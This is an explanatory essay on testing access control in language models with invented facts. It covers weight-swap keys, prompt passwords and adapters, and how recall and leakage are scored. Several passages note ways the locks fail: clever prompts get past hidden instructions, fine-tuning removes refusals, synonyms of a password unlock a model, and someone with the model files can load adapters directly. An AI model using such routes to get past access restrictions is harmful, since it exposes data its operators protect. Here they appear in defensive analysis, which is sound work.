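# Recalling synthetic facts inserted by fine-tuning: what such experiments show about knowledge acquisition and access control in language models

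## Background: facts in a model's weights and the need for invented ones

A large language model can answer questions using facts it learned in training, which are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers sometimes want only some users to have access to that knowledge. In one proposal, the model has only public knowledge by default, and a secret key makes the same weights yield restricted knowledge as well. To test such a model, researchers invent facts, train the model on them, and ask for them with and without the key.

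El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, ran a test of this kind on a Tiered Language Model (TLM), whose key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the weights. They wrote biographies of 400 fictional people. One of them, Alice, is a 42-year-old doctor who enjoys swimming and earns $83,472. Her salary is a synthetic fact, meaning an invented statement that cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training.

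### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified example in which only four tokens can follow "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Answers to questions are produced the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a trained model should make "Charles" a likely next token and then, once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin".

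The program needs a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "all". Because nothing is left to chance, the same model and prompt always produce the same text. In everyday use that text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and most systems pick with some randomness instead. Repeatability is useful in a test, but greedy decoding shows only the top-ranked token. If a model ranks Alice's true salary second, it prints a wrong one, and its output may look just like that of a model that has no information about her.

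The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, predicting each next token as it goes. After every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next become a little more probable. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

loss = −log p(true next token).

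A token predicted with probability 1 has a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, the probability of 0.44 for "all" gives a loss of 0.82, and if the text had continued with "that" instead, the loss would have been 2.53. Published loss figures are averages over many tokens.

Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on new text, usually far less of it, with the same loss, and changes some or all of the weights. For the biography test, El Feghali and colleagues pretrained a model with 180 million weights (or parameters) on 18 billion tokens of English web text, then fine-tuned it on about 7 million tokens of biographies, counting repeats.

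The invented salaries are whole-dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000, and Alice's is $83,472. If a model has no information about Alice and spreads its probability evenly over that range, it gives the correct figure about one chance in 400,000, which is a total loss of 12.9 over the figure's tokens. To bring that loss near zero, training on those 7 million tokens has to change the weights so that, after a text about Alice, the model puts nearly all its probability on those digits.

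From then on, the model can supply the salary even when the prompt leaves it out. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for facts that training has put into the weights, as opposed to facts a system fetches from an outside source while answering. A user could also paste Alice's biography into the prompt, and the model could copy the salary from there. But prompting doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation would start without the biography.

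Researchers have some idea of where a model's weights store facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews this work. Geva and colleagues found in 2021 that the feed-forward layers, a main component of the transformer networks behind current models, function as a kind of lookup memory. Later studies traced individual facts to particular neurons and edited those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models store roughly 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and a later study estimated about 3.6. One salary out of 400,000 possible ones amounts to 18.6 bits, so by these estimates it takes up the equivalent of five to nine parameters. That is an average over a whole model, not a count of specific weights that hold one salary, but it suggests that capacity is not the difficulty. All 400 salaries together come to some 7,400 bits, and the part of the model that the key rearranges has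 about nine million parameters.

A model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer several differently worded questions, including reversed ones that give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them unless they could work through intermediate steps before answering. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent, which makes it hard to show that a model does not contain something.

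### Restricted knowledge in a shared model

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes a health clinic where doctors, nurses, technicians, office staff and patients all put questions to one model. The clinic's access rules let each role see only certain files. If the clinic fine-tunes the model on all the records, those rules stop working, because the weights have no file permissions. Restricting access to a payroll file protects Alice's salary when it is stored there, but the weights contain no separate file to restrict.

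The obvious ways to control who can get information from a model have drawbacks. An operator can put hidden instructions before each conversation telling the model to withhold certain information from certain people, but users can often get around them with a cleverly written prompt. An organisation can train a separate model for each level of access, but *DOMBA*, a paper on access-controlled language models, argues that each model then has too little data to learn from.

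All of this assumes that the operator keeps the model on its own computers and can check who is asking. A developer that publishes the weights for download gives up that control. Thinking Machines has published the weights of two models. Its statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls release irreversible and concedes that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives no lasting protection, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The company did this to its own models as part of its safety testing.

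In El Feghali and colleagues' view, a developer who wants to protect a sensitive capability has had to either remove it for everybody or keep the model behind a closed service. TLMs are their attempt at a third option. Everyone downloads the same weights, and authorised users also receive a key. The model is in its public configuration when no key is applied and in its keyed configuration when an authorised user applies one.

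A test of such a model has to show that the keyed configuration has learned the restricted facts (acquisition) and that the public configuration does not give them (separation). Neither result is useful without the other, as the four possible outcomes show.

| | Public configuration does not give the facts | Public configuration gives the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyed configuration gives the facts** | Acquisition and separation: the lock works | Acquisition only: an ordinary fine-tuned model, open to everyone |
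| **Keyed configuration does not give the facts** | Separation only: a model that learned nothing lands here | Neither: the key hides what it should unlock |

The lower left cell is easy to mistake for success. If a developer forgot to run the fine-tuning, the public configuration would score zero, just as it would with working access control, and the separation would be perfect. Only the score with the key distinguishes the two cases. The upper right cell is equally easy to reach, since ordinary fine-tuning produces that result. A public configuration that printed gibberish would also pass the separation test, so El Feghali and colleagues also require both configurations to remain competent on public text.

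Other work on access control also measures both leakage and usefulness to authorised users, but combining the two into a single score can mislead. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the rate at which restricted terms appear in answers and the rate at which authorised users get what they asked for, then combines the second rate with one minus the first. If the combination is a plain average, a model that learned nothing scores 0.5, because it has no violations and satisfies no requests, and a model that reveals everything to everyone also scores 0.5.

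Jayaraman and colleagues instead measure "access advantage". They send the same query with the right credentials and with the wrong ones, score each response between 0 and 1, and take the difference. Both worthless models then get zero, as they should. But a model that scores 1.0 with the right credentials and 0.5 with the wrong ones gets the same result as a model that scores 0.5 and 0, although the first has leaked heavily and the second has only learned badly. Jayaraman and colleagues insist that access control is absolute and that probabilistic protection is not enough. By that standard, it seems better to keep the two scores separate, as the biography test does.

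### Why the facts have to be invented

A test with real secrets would be more convincing, but it mostly can't be done well. The experimenters would have to hold the secret material, and a lock that failed would release it. Nobody else could check the result without getting the material too. With invented facts, or none, a laboratory can publish both the model and its key, as McGill-NLP does on the page for *TLM-70M*, so that anyone can switch between the two configurations. No one could do that if the key unlocked a dangerous protocol.

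A less obvious problem is that the model may already know the secret fact from pretraining. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) note in *FictionalQA* that pretraining text is so vast that it is very hard to establish how often a given fact occurred in it. A version of this problem is data contamination, where test questions appear in the training text and inflate the score. In a test with a key, prior knowledge undermines both claims. If the keyed configuration gives a real fact, the model may not have learned it from fine-tuning. If the public configuration gives one, the lock may have leaked, or the model may have learned the fact in pretraining.

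The risk that a model already knows a secret from pretraining depends on the secret and the model. Calderon and colleagues' figure of 95 to 98% is for very large models and Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training material. A clinic's patient files should not be on the web, and a model with 180 million parameters holds far less than GPT-5. But Thinking Machines argues that much of the dangerous technical knowledge in biology consists of specific findings (protocols, reagents, conditions) that a model picks up from particular documents in its pretraining text. A model may therefore have already seen the kind of secret that worries people most. Alice's invented salary avoids this problem because no document about it existed before the experiment.

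The remaining reason for using invented facts is that the models are small. El Feghali and colleagues built TLMs with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and they describe their tasks as stand-ins for sensitive capabilities, "which we cannot evaluate directly at our current model scale". The series of models that McGill-NLP has since listed runs from 20 million to the same 650 million, so the constraint still holds. A model this small would probably fail to apply a restricted virology method even with the key. That result would fall in the lower left cell of the table and would not show whether the lock works.

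The group therefore chose tasks that a small model can manage: writing in a new language, following instructions, and recalling the biographies. They argue that working at a small scale isolates the mechanism, because they could train many variants and compare them under controlled conditions, which would be far too expensive with a frontier model. That is a fair argument when the first question is whether a key of this kind can separate anything at all. But a salary is very different from a virology method, and that difference is the main thing to keep in mind when judging the results.

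In return, the biographies give a clear test of recall. The tester gives the model three of the four statements about Alice (her profession, age and hobby), starts the fourth with "She earns", and has the model finish the sentence by greedy decoding. The answer is correct only if the figure is $83,472. The tester then repeats the test in the other configuration.

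## What a keyed configuration is and how it is trained

To ask both configurations the same question about Alice, the tester needs a way to switch between them. El Feghali and colleagues define a configuration as a function C that takes a model's weights, θ, and returns the weights the model will run with. In the public configuration, C returns θ unchanged, while in the keyed configuration it moves some of the weights to different positions without changing their values.

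Other designs use a different kind of key. A developer can train a model to respond to a password in the prompt, so that all users get the same weights. Or the developer can keep the restricted knowledge in a module, an extra set of weights that the operator adds only for authorised users. The choice mainly affects whether people without the key receive weights changed by training on the restricted material. They do with a password or a rearrangement, but not with a module.

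### Passwords in the prompt

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a password of ten random tokens, which an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Training uses pairs of responses to the same question and makes one response more probable relative to the other. For restricted questions, it favours the detailed answer over a refusal if the system prompt contains the password, and the refusal otherwise. The model should answer unrestricted questions with or without the password.

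One of Liu and colleagues' two tests uses TOFU, a published set of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. It was generated with GPT-4 for research on making models forget. Because these authors were not in the models' training data, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the whole set, then trained them to lock the 400 answers about 20 of the authors. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order.

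| Model | Before learning TOFU | After learning TOFU | Locked, with password | Locked, without password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.281 | 0.947 | 0.933 | Refusal |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.317 | 0.963 | 0.958 | Refusal |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.976 | Refusal |

Authorised users get almost the same results with the lock as without it. The first column also shows a weakness of the measure, since a model with no knowledge of an author still scores about 0.3 by using some of the right words. Exact match on a salary gives no such partial credit.

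The label "Refusal" in the last column seems too generous. Liu and colleagues also report how accurately each model chose between answering and refusing. On TOFU the accuracy was 95 to 98%, but a model that answered every question would score 90.91%. That figure fits a test of 4,400 questions in which only 400, the locked ones without the password, call for a refusal. If the test was made up that way, the published precision and recall imply that Llama 2 7B answered about 69 of those 400 questions, Llama 3 8B about 43 and Llama 2 13B about 5. These counts don't show whether the answers were right. They are also hard to reconcile with another result, in which the models refused every restricted question that came with a wrong password. Still, 69 out of 400 is 17%, which is hard to see in an overall accuracy of 96% because most of the questions were public.

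The other test locks medical knowledge, using questions from an online forum where doctors reply to patients. GPT-4 graded the answers, and Llama 2 7B scored 75.4 before any fine-tuning and 84.1 after training with the password. Most of the knowledge the password unlocked was therefore in the model before the experiment. On TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors, the same model's score rose from 0.281 to 0.933, which is much better evidence of acquisition.

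Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, consider a different threat, in which a company fine-tunes a model through a commercial service and then loses its login credentials. Their password is the greeting "Hey! SylphicMind!". They put it before 90% of the training questions and keep the correct answers. The other 10% have no greeting, and their answer is always "Sorry, I don't know."

Su and colleagues tested this lock, IdentityLock, on existing sets of exam questions and dialogues. They report a pass rate, the share of questions that get past the lock. They define a pass as a correct answer, but the measure must count any answer that isn't a refusal, because the ordinary fine-tuned models have pass rates of 100% and accuracies as low as 24%. With the greeting, nearly all pass rates were between 98 and 100%. Without it, most were close to zero, but GLM-4-9B answered 14% of the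 questions in one exam set, and GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, answered 1% of exam questions and 19% of medical ones. ChatGPT had generated the medical conversations, but Su and colleagues did not invent any facts for the models to learn. The results show how well the greeting controls whether a model answers, and much less about whether fine-tuning taught it anything.

Su and colleagues also found that when the wake word was an ordinary English word, its synonyms unlocked the model almost every time. Unlike login software, which accepts only the exact password, a language model has only learned to associate certain inputs with certain outputs, so similar inputs may have the same effect. Similar inputs unlocked the model less often when the wake word was an invented name, and less often still with Liu and colleagues' random tokens.

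In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) trains a model to print a block marker when the prompt contains no key. Khan also adds code that scrambles the model's internal numbers just before they are turned into token probabilities, by shuffling them, flipping some of their signs and reflecting them. The correct key makes the code undo the scrambling. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* also works on a model's internal numbers while it runs, by steering them towards what the user is allowed to see.

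Khan tested general usefulness with 20 items each for summaries, school mathematics and prediction of ordinary text. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.257 for summaries with the key and zero without it. On mathematics it scored 67% with the key, against 94% for the original model, but 20 items are too few to establish how much the lock reduces accuracy. Its perplexity on ordinary text, which is the exponential of the average loss, rose from 31 with the key to 1.25 million without it, corresponding to losses of 3.4 and 14.0. A uniform guess over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8, so the model without the key does worse than uniform guessing, as one would expect after training it to predict the block marker instead.

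K-OTG has separate keys for general, coding and mathematical work. The right key produced useful output for at least 91% of prompts and a wrong one for at most 10%. In normal service, a request without a key never reaches the model because the server returns the block marker itself, so a score of zero for useful output without a key would be evidence about the server rather than the model. Khan acknowledges assuming that nobody can remove the scrambling code. That assumption fails once people can download the model and run it with their own software.

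Liu and colleagues, Su and colleagues and Khan all train a refusal or a block marker into weights that may still contain the restricted knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues moved the key out of the prompt because earlier work had found that further training can undo prompt passwords.

### Separate modules

The usual way to build a removable module is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose a weight matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. The pair, called an adapter, has only 16,000 numbers, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

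*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) trains one adapter for each "silo", a body of data that an organisation keeps separate. When a user logs in, ordinary access software checks which silos that person may see, and the system loads only the adapters for those silos. Training a separate model for each combination of silos would instead require 7 models for three silos and 1,023 for ten.

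Users with access to several silos will ask questions that need all of them, but each adapter was trained on only one. Alabdulkareem and colleagues' better solution is to run the model once with each permitted adapter and, for every possible next token, keep the highest score from any run. The method assumes that only one silo is relevant to most tokens, and that the adapter for that silo will make the most confident prediction.

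In their test, the model translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The prompt doesn't contain the table and column names, so the model must have already learned them. In one version, the columns have arbitrary names, such as "sloth" for an appliance's height and "pony" for its availability. Nobody could guess these names from general knowledge, so they are synthetic facts, much like Alice's salary.

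In a later workshop version of the paper, Alabdulkareem and colleagues score each query by the number of edits needed to correct it, on a normalised scale where zero is perfect. Their method averaged 0.19 over single silos and combinations, while a published method that adds the adapters together averaged 1.95. One model trained on all three silos at once, which would be insecure, averaged 0.35 because it did badly on questions that combined silos. They don't give exact-match scores for their own method because they consider the measure too coarse to separate the methods. The result is good evidence that the combined model comes close to the right query, but it doesn't show how often the query is exactly right.

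In SecureLLM, a user without permission for a silo talks to a model whose weights were never trained on that silo, so no prompt can extract its contents. Alabdulkareem and colleagues call this provable security. It depends on the login system and on the operator keeping the other adapters private, but organisations already rely on both to protect their files.

A password in the prompt can also select a module. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train one adapter that reveals personal data and another that masks it. A small network selects between them based on a secret token at the start of the prompt. In their tests on real emails, court cases and reviews, it selected the correct adapter every time. They assume that outsiders see only the model's output. Someone with the model's files could load the revealing adapter directly.

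Modules are a problem for a developer who wants to publish everything. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding some of the weights defeats much of the purpose of an open release, since outside researchers can't study the missing weights. Authorised users also have to receive the module itself, which contains the restricted knowledge. A TLM key contains only positions, and El Feghali and colleagues estimate that it would take up far less space than an adapter.

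### Rearranging the weights

Inside a transformer, each token is represented by a vector, a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. The components of each layer read the vector and add something to it. A TLM key moves two sorts of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Neurons of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is another name for the feed-forward part of a layer, each compute one number from the vector x:

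a = g(u·x + b)

and then add a·d to the vector. Here u and b are the weights with which the neuron reads, d the weights with which it writes, and g a fixed function that lets positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones.

A neuron swap exchanges the u, b and d of a neuron in one layer with those of a neuron in another. A head swap exchanges all the weights that two attention heads use to read and write. The key for the 180-million-parameter TLM consists of 878 neuron swaps and 2 head swaps, which El Feghali and colleagues drew at random.

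A toy model with two layers of one neuron each shows the effect. The vector is a single number, and g(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron A has u = 1, b = 0 and d = 2. Neuron B has u = 1, b = −2 and d = 5. The input is 1.

- Public configuration (A, then B): 1 + 2·g(1) = 3, then 3 + 5·g(3 − 2) = 8.
- Keyed configuration (B, then A): 1 + 5·g(1 − 2) = 1, then 1 + 2·g(1) = 3.

The same six weights give 8 in one order and 3 in the other. If both neurons were in the same layer, both would receive the input 1 and their order wouldn't matter, because a layer adds up its neurons' outputs. This is presumably why the keys swap components only between layers. Making the same swaps again restores the public configuration. Applying the key to the 180-million-parameter model takes about a millisecond on a current data-centre chip.

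#### Why the key has to be there from the start

Neither answer is better in the toy model, but swaps disturb a trained model because each layer has learned to work with what the layers before it produce. El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary published model, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the swaps involved 5% of the weights, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They put chance at about 10%, but the standard MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing should get 25%. Measured against 25%, the swaps removed about half of the model's lead over guessing.

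To test whether fine-tuning could repair the damage, they also fine-tuned an ordinary 180-million-parameter model, using Spanish text as the private data. With the key applied, the model's loss on English started above 5 and fell during training, but it never reached the level of a TLM in either configuration. This experiment gives the better argument for building the key in early, because it tests the shortcut a developer would want to take. However, it covers only one small model and a fine-tuning run that changed only the swapped weights.

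A TLM therefore has its key from the first step of pretraining. In the basic version of the procedure, the model processes each batch of public text twice, once in each configuration. Each pass yields a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every weight so as to reduce the loss. The two groups of weights use these gradients differently:

- tier parameters: gradient from the keyed pass only
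- all other weights: ½ × gradient from the public pass + ½ × gradient from the keyed pass

The public configuration's loss does not update the tier parameters, so training can reduce that loss only by changing the other 95% of the weights, and the public configuration learns to rely on those. This reliance is useful later, when fine-tuning changes the tier parameters. Pretraining uses no restricted material, so at the end of it both configurations are general English models, and applying the key gives a user nothing extra.

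Running two passes for each batch roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues found that running the keyed pass only once every 20 steps worked nearly as well and added only about 5% to the computation. The public configuration also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

#### Adding the restricted facts

In the second stage, private fine-tuning, El Feghali and colleagues apply the key and train only the tier parameters on the biographies, freezing the other 95% of the weights. The difficulty is that the public configuration also uses these parameters, in their original positions.

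The toy model has the same problem. Suppose the private data require the keyed output to be 4 instead of 3. Raising A's d from 2 to 3 does this, but it also raises the public output from 8 to 14. If B's b changes from −2 to −3.2 at the same time, the public output returns to 8 and the keyed output stays at 4. So a combined change can teach the keyed configuration something without changing the public output, but training has to find that change.

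The quantity that fine-tuning minimises is

L = L_priv + β·KL.

L_priv is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of the keyed configuration on the private text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the public configuration's predictions on public text have moved from what they were after pretraining. If p is the old probability of each possible next token and q the new one, then

KL = Σ p · log(p/q),

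summed over all the tokens and averaged over many positions in the text. In the earlier example the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If fine-tuning left every probability unchanged, the divergence would be zero. If it exchanged those two, the divergence would be 0.032. The weight β sets how much such drift counts against progress on the private text, and El Feghali and colleagues use 0.1. They also add a small penalty that discourages large changes to the tier parameters.

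In tests on Spanish text, a smaller β let the keyed configuration learn more and the public one drift further. Larger keys also improved learning on the private text but slightly raised the loss in pretraining. With the standard settings, the keyed configuration reached about the same loss on Spanish as an ordinary model with the same share of its weights trained. Using a key doesn't seem to make private material much harder to learn, at least at this size.

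No term in the objective penalises the public configuration for giving Alice's salary. The KL term applies only to public text, and keeping the model's behaviour unchanged there doesn't keep it unchanged elsewhere. In the toy model, the pair of changes that kept the public output at 8 for an input of 1 would move it from 26 to 32 for an input of 2. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, train their model directly to refuse the restricted questions. If a TLM doesn't give the salary in its public configuration, that is a result of how its weights are arranged and trained, and only a test can establish that the salary is withheld.

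El Feghali and colleagues also tried training without the KL term. This saves memory because it needs no frozen copy of the pretrained model. The training loss combines the loss on private text in the keyed configuration, weighted 0.7, with the loss on public text in each of the two configurations, weighted 0.15 each. Without the KL term, the keyed configuration learned Spanish better, but the public one kept slightly less of its earlier behaviour. The main experiments used the KL term.

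Pretraining the 180-million-parameter model took about 12 hours on eight H100 chips, and fine-tuning it on the biographies took another half an hour.

One model can have several keys, each of which rearranges its own 5% of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues trained three in turn, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and added another KL term to keep each new language from erasing the earlier ones. Each keyed configuration learned its language, and the public configuration's loss on English varied by less than 0.005. Access is cumulative, so a user cleared for Spanish also gets German and Turkish. That would suit ranked clearances, but not a clinic where office staff may see bills and nurses may see charts, because neither group should get everything the other has. SecureLLM's adapters can handle that case because the operator can load any combination of them.

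## What makes an invented fact usable as a test

To work as a test, an invented fact must be new to the model, hard to guess and independent of the other facts in the set, and it must have one answer that a program can check. Otherwise, a model can score well without having learned the facts, or score badly even though it has learned them.

### How facts fail

Whether a number is new to a model depends on the model's earlier training. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 parameters on it. When they entered the sentence up to the first three digits, greedy decoding produced the rest. This was good evidence of memorisation, because the model's only other training text was the news. The same sentence would be a poor test of a current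 model, because one pretrained on web text might complete the number before any fine-tuning. An American wallet maker printed the number on sample cards in the 1930s, thousands of people took it for their own, and the story appears on many web pages. Asking the model the test questions before fine-tuning would catch most cases like this.

Facts are easy to guess when a language model makes them up without guidance. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe an early draft of the set of fictitious authors that Liu and colleagues later locked behind a password. They asked GPT-4 for 50 authors and left the details to it. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very many of them in 1975, and August was an especially common birth month. Most of the book titles used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model with no information about an author could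 answer "1975" and be right far more often than if the birth years had been spread evenly.

Independence means that knowing some of the facts doesn't help to guess the others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and chose all their attributes at random except the city where each person works, which depends on the employer. Anya Briar Forger, for example, works in Menlo Park because her employer is Meta. A model can learn this connection from the biographies of other Meta employees and then give her city without having learned it from her own biography. It can also get many cities right by always answering New York, where many of the companies have their headquarters.

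The fourth problem is an answer that a program can't mark. One question in FictionalQA, the dataset by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is what a diary came to symbolize. The correct choice is "shared suffering", but someone who understood the story perfectly could still choose "shared suffering and humanity", which counts as wrong.

Maini and colleagues face a milder form of this problem because their answers are whole sentences, and a correct answer can take many forms. Besides word overlap, they use a "truth ratio":

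R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

R is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, all of them written by GPT-4. Each probability is first raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers aren't penalised. If the reworded answer then gets 0.4 and the wrong ones average 0.1, R is 0.25. Any value below 1 means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the average wrong one. The ratio can reveal knowledge that the model's printed answer doesn't show, but it also depends on how plausible GPT-4 made the wrong answers, which isn't a concern when the invented fact is a salary.

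### The 400 biographies

El Feghali and colleagues built their dataset from word lists and random draws. They had 200 male and 200 female first names, just enough to give each of 400 people a different one. Professions and hobbies came from two pools of more than 400 entries each, salaries from the whole-dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000, and ages from 22 to 85. No two people share a profession, a hobby or a salary. Some must share an age, because the range contains only 64 ages, although the paper describes all four attributes as unique.

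Salaries are deliberately not round numbers. If every salary were a multiple of $1,000, there would be only 401 possibilities, and Alice's would be about as easy to guess as her hobby.

Each attribute has one fixed sentence pattern: the person "works as a" something, "is" so many years old, "enjoys" something and "earns" an amount. The first sentence uses the person's name, and the others use "he" or "she". The dataset includes all 24 possible orders of the four sentences for every person, so the position of a sentence gives no clue to its content. This makes 9,600 short texts. Fine-tuning repeated the full set about 27 times, so the model was trained on each person's salary roughly 650 times.

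El Feghali and colleagues' dataset has 400 biographies containing 1,600 attribute values, though they report their results as recall of "400 facts". The test covers all 1,600 values, because the score is an average over the 24 orders of the four attributes, and each attribute comes last, as the target, in six of them. An intermediate score would be hard to interpret, because a model that recalled every profession and hobby but no ages or salaries would get 50%, and so would a model that recalled everything about half the people.

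The more possibilities there are for each value, the more a model has to learn. A value chosen uniformly at random from N possibilities carries log₂ N bits of information, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 64 | 6.0 | 1.6% |
| Profession | about 400 | 8.6 | 0.25% |
| Hobby | about 400 | 8.6 | 0.25% |
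| Salary | 400,001 | 18.6 | 0.00025% |

That adds up to about 42 bits per person and at most about 16,800 bits for all 400 people. The true total is somewhat lower because no two people share a profession, hobby or salary. If the pool of professions had exactly 400 entries, every profession would be used once, and the only information would be who has which. That takes log₂(400!), or about 2,890 bits, instead of 3,460. With the same correction for hobbies, the total falls to about 15,600 bits. The correction for salaries is less than one bit.

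Either total is far below what the tier parameters could hold, so the biographies test whether a key can protect facts, but not how many it can protect.

The ban on repeats also slightly weakens independence. With a pool of exactly 400 professions, someone who knew 399 of the assignments could infer the last. Someone who knew 200 could rule those professions out and would have a 1 in 200 chance of guessing each remaining one, instead of 1 in 400. For salaries, ruling out known values gives a negligible advantage.

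Banning repeated professions prevents a model from scoring well by always guessing a common one. A pretrained model may well favour "doctor" over rarer professions, but if only one of the 400 people in the dataset is a doctor, answering "doctor" every time is right for only that person.

Guessing can still produce a small score, mostly through ages. A model that guessed evenly between 22 and 85 would get 1 in 64 ages right. Since age is the target in 6 of the 24 orders, its overall score would be about 0.4%, or about 38 of the 9,600 prompts. Guesses at professions and hobbies would bring the score to about 0.5%, so a public configuration with that score would not necessarily be leaking anything.

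A correct salary would be much stronger evidence of a leak than a correct age. If a model made one random guess at each of the 400 salaries, the expected number of correct answers would be 0.001. The overall average weights the two equally, so scoring each of the four attributes separately would make the test more informative without any new experiments.

El Feghali and colleagues also define a partial match, the share of the answer's tokens that the model produces in the right position. For salaries, this is a weaker test than exact match. If the tokenizer treats the comma in $83,472 as its own token, a model can get credit for the comma while getting every digit wrong.

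### Random strings

After the social security number, Carlini and colleagues moved to random numbers, and their method is the strictest of the designs considered here. The text they insert, which they call a canary, has a fixed part and a random part, as in "The random number is 281265017". Nine random digits allow a billion possibilities, or about 30 bits, compared with 18.6 bits for a salary. Because the number is unrelated to the rest of the training text, learning it doesn't help the model predict anything else. Carlini and colleagues also vary how often the canary appears, from once to thousands of times, whereas every biography appears equally often.

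With a random canary, the tester can list every number that could have been there instead. This makes a finer measure than exact match possible. The tester has the model assign a probability to every candidate, ranks them, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one).

The exposure of Alice's salary is highest, at 18.6, when $83,472 ranks first among the 400,001 candidates. If it ranks second, exposure is still 17.6, although exact match gives zero. At rank 1,000, exposure is 8.6. If the model has learned nothing about her salary, the true figure is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half, so the median exposure is 1.

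In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the true number was the most probable of a billion candidates. The runner-up differed by a single digit and was about 15 times less probable. An exact-match test using greedy decoding from "The random number is" would still have scored the model zero, because the most probable first digit was 0 and the true number begins with 2.

Researchers now use the same approach for fine-tuning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), the canaries are training examples that contain secret codes. Comparing the probability of the true code with that of other codes can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never prints the code. The paper also cautions that exposure depends on the set of candidates. An exposure of 18 would rank a salary first or second among its candidates, but would rank a nine-digit number about 3,800th.

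Canaries easily meet all four requirements, but they are hardly knowledge. A model that completes "The random number is" has learned a string of digits rather than something about a person or a procedure. Alice's salary is similar to a canary, but it has fewer possible values, and the model has to connect the right value with the right person.

The biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li go further in this direction. Each has six attributes, including a birth date with 67,200 possible values. Each attribute has about 50 sentence patterns, compared with one in the data of El Feghali and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch without web text, so the facts could not have appeared in earlier training data. They also asked separate questions, such as where a person was born, and accepted only exact answers. El Feghali and colleagues have the model complete a familiar sentence,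 which is an easier task.

### Stories written by a language model

Templates produce text that doesn't read like a real document. A language model can write more natural text, but then the tester has to control what it invents.

Maini and colleagues avoided the cluster of birth years around 1975 by choosing the details themselves. For each invented author, they gave GPT-4 a birthplace, gender, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and title words taken from real books, then asked for 20 questions and answers. Looking through the results, they found the invented authors much more varied. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the resulting dataset, TOFU, the de facto testbed for research on making language models forget.

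However, the instructions to GPT-4 created new connections between the facts by requiring a name that suited the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, and book titles that suited the genre. An author's name is therefore a clue to where the author was born. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026), which adapts TOFU to test whether a retrieval system can suppress selected topics, describes the facts to hide and the facts to keep as tightly coupled around the author's identity. These connections matter less if the aim is to forget everything about an author than if a tester reveals some facts and checks whether the others stay hidden.

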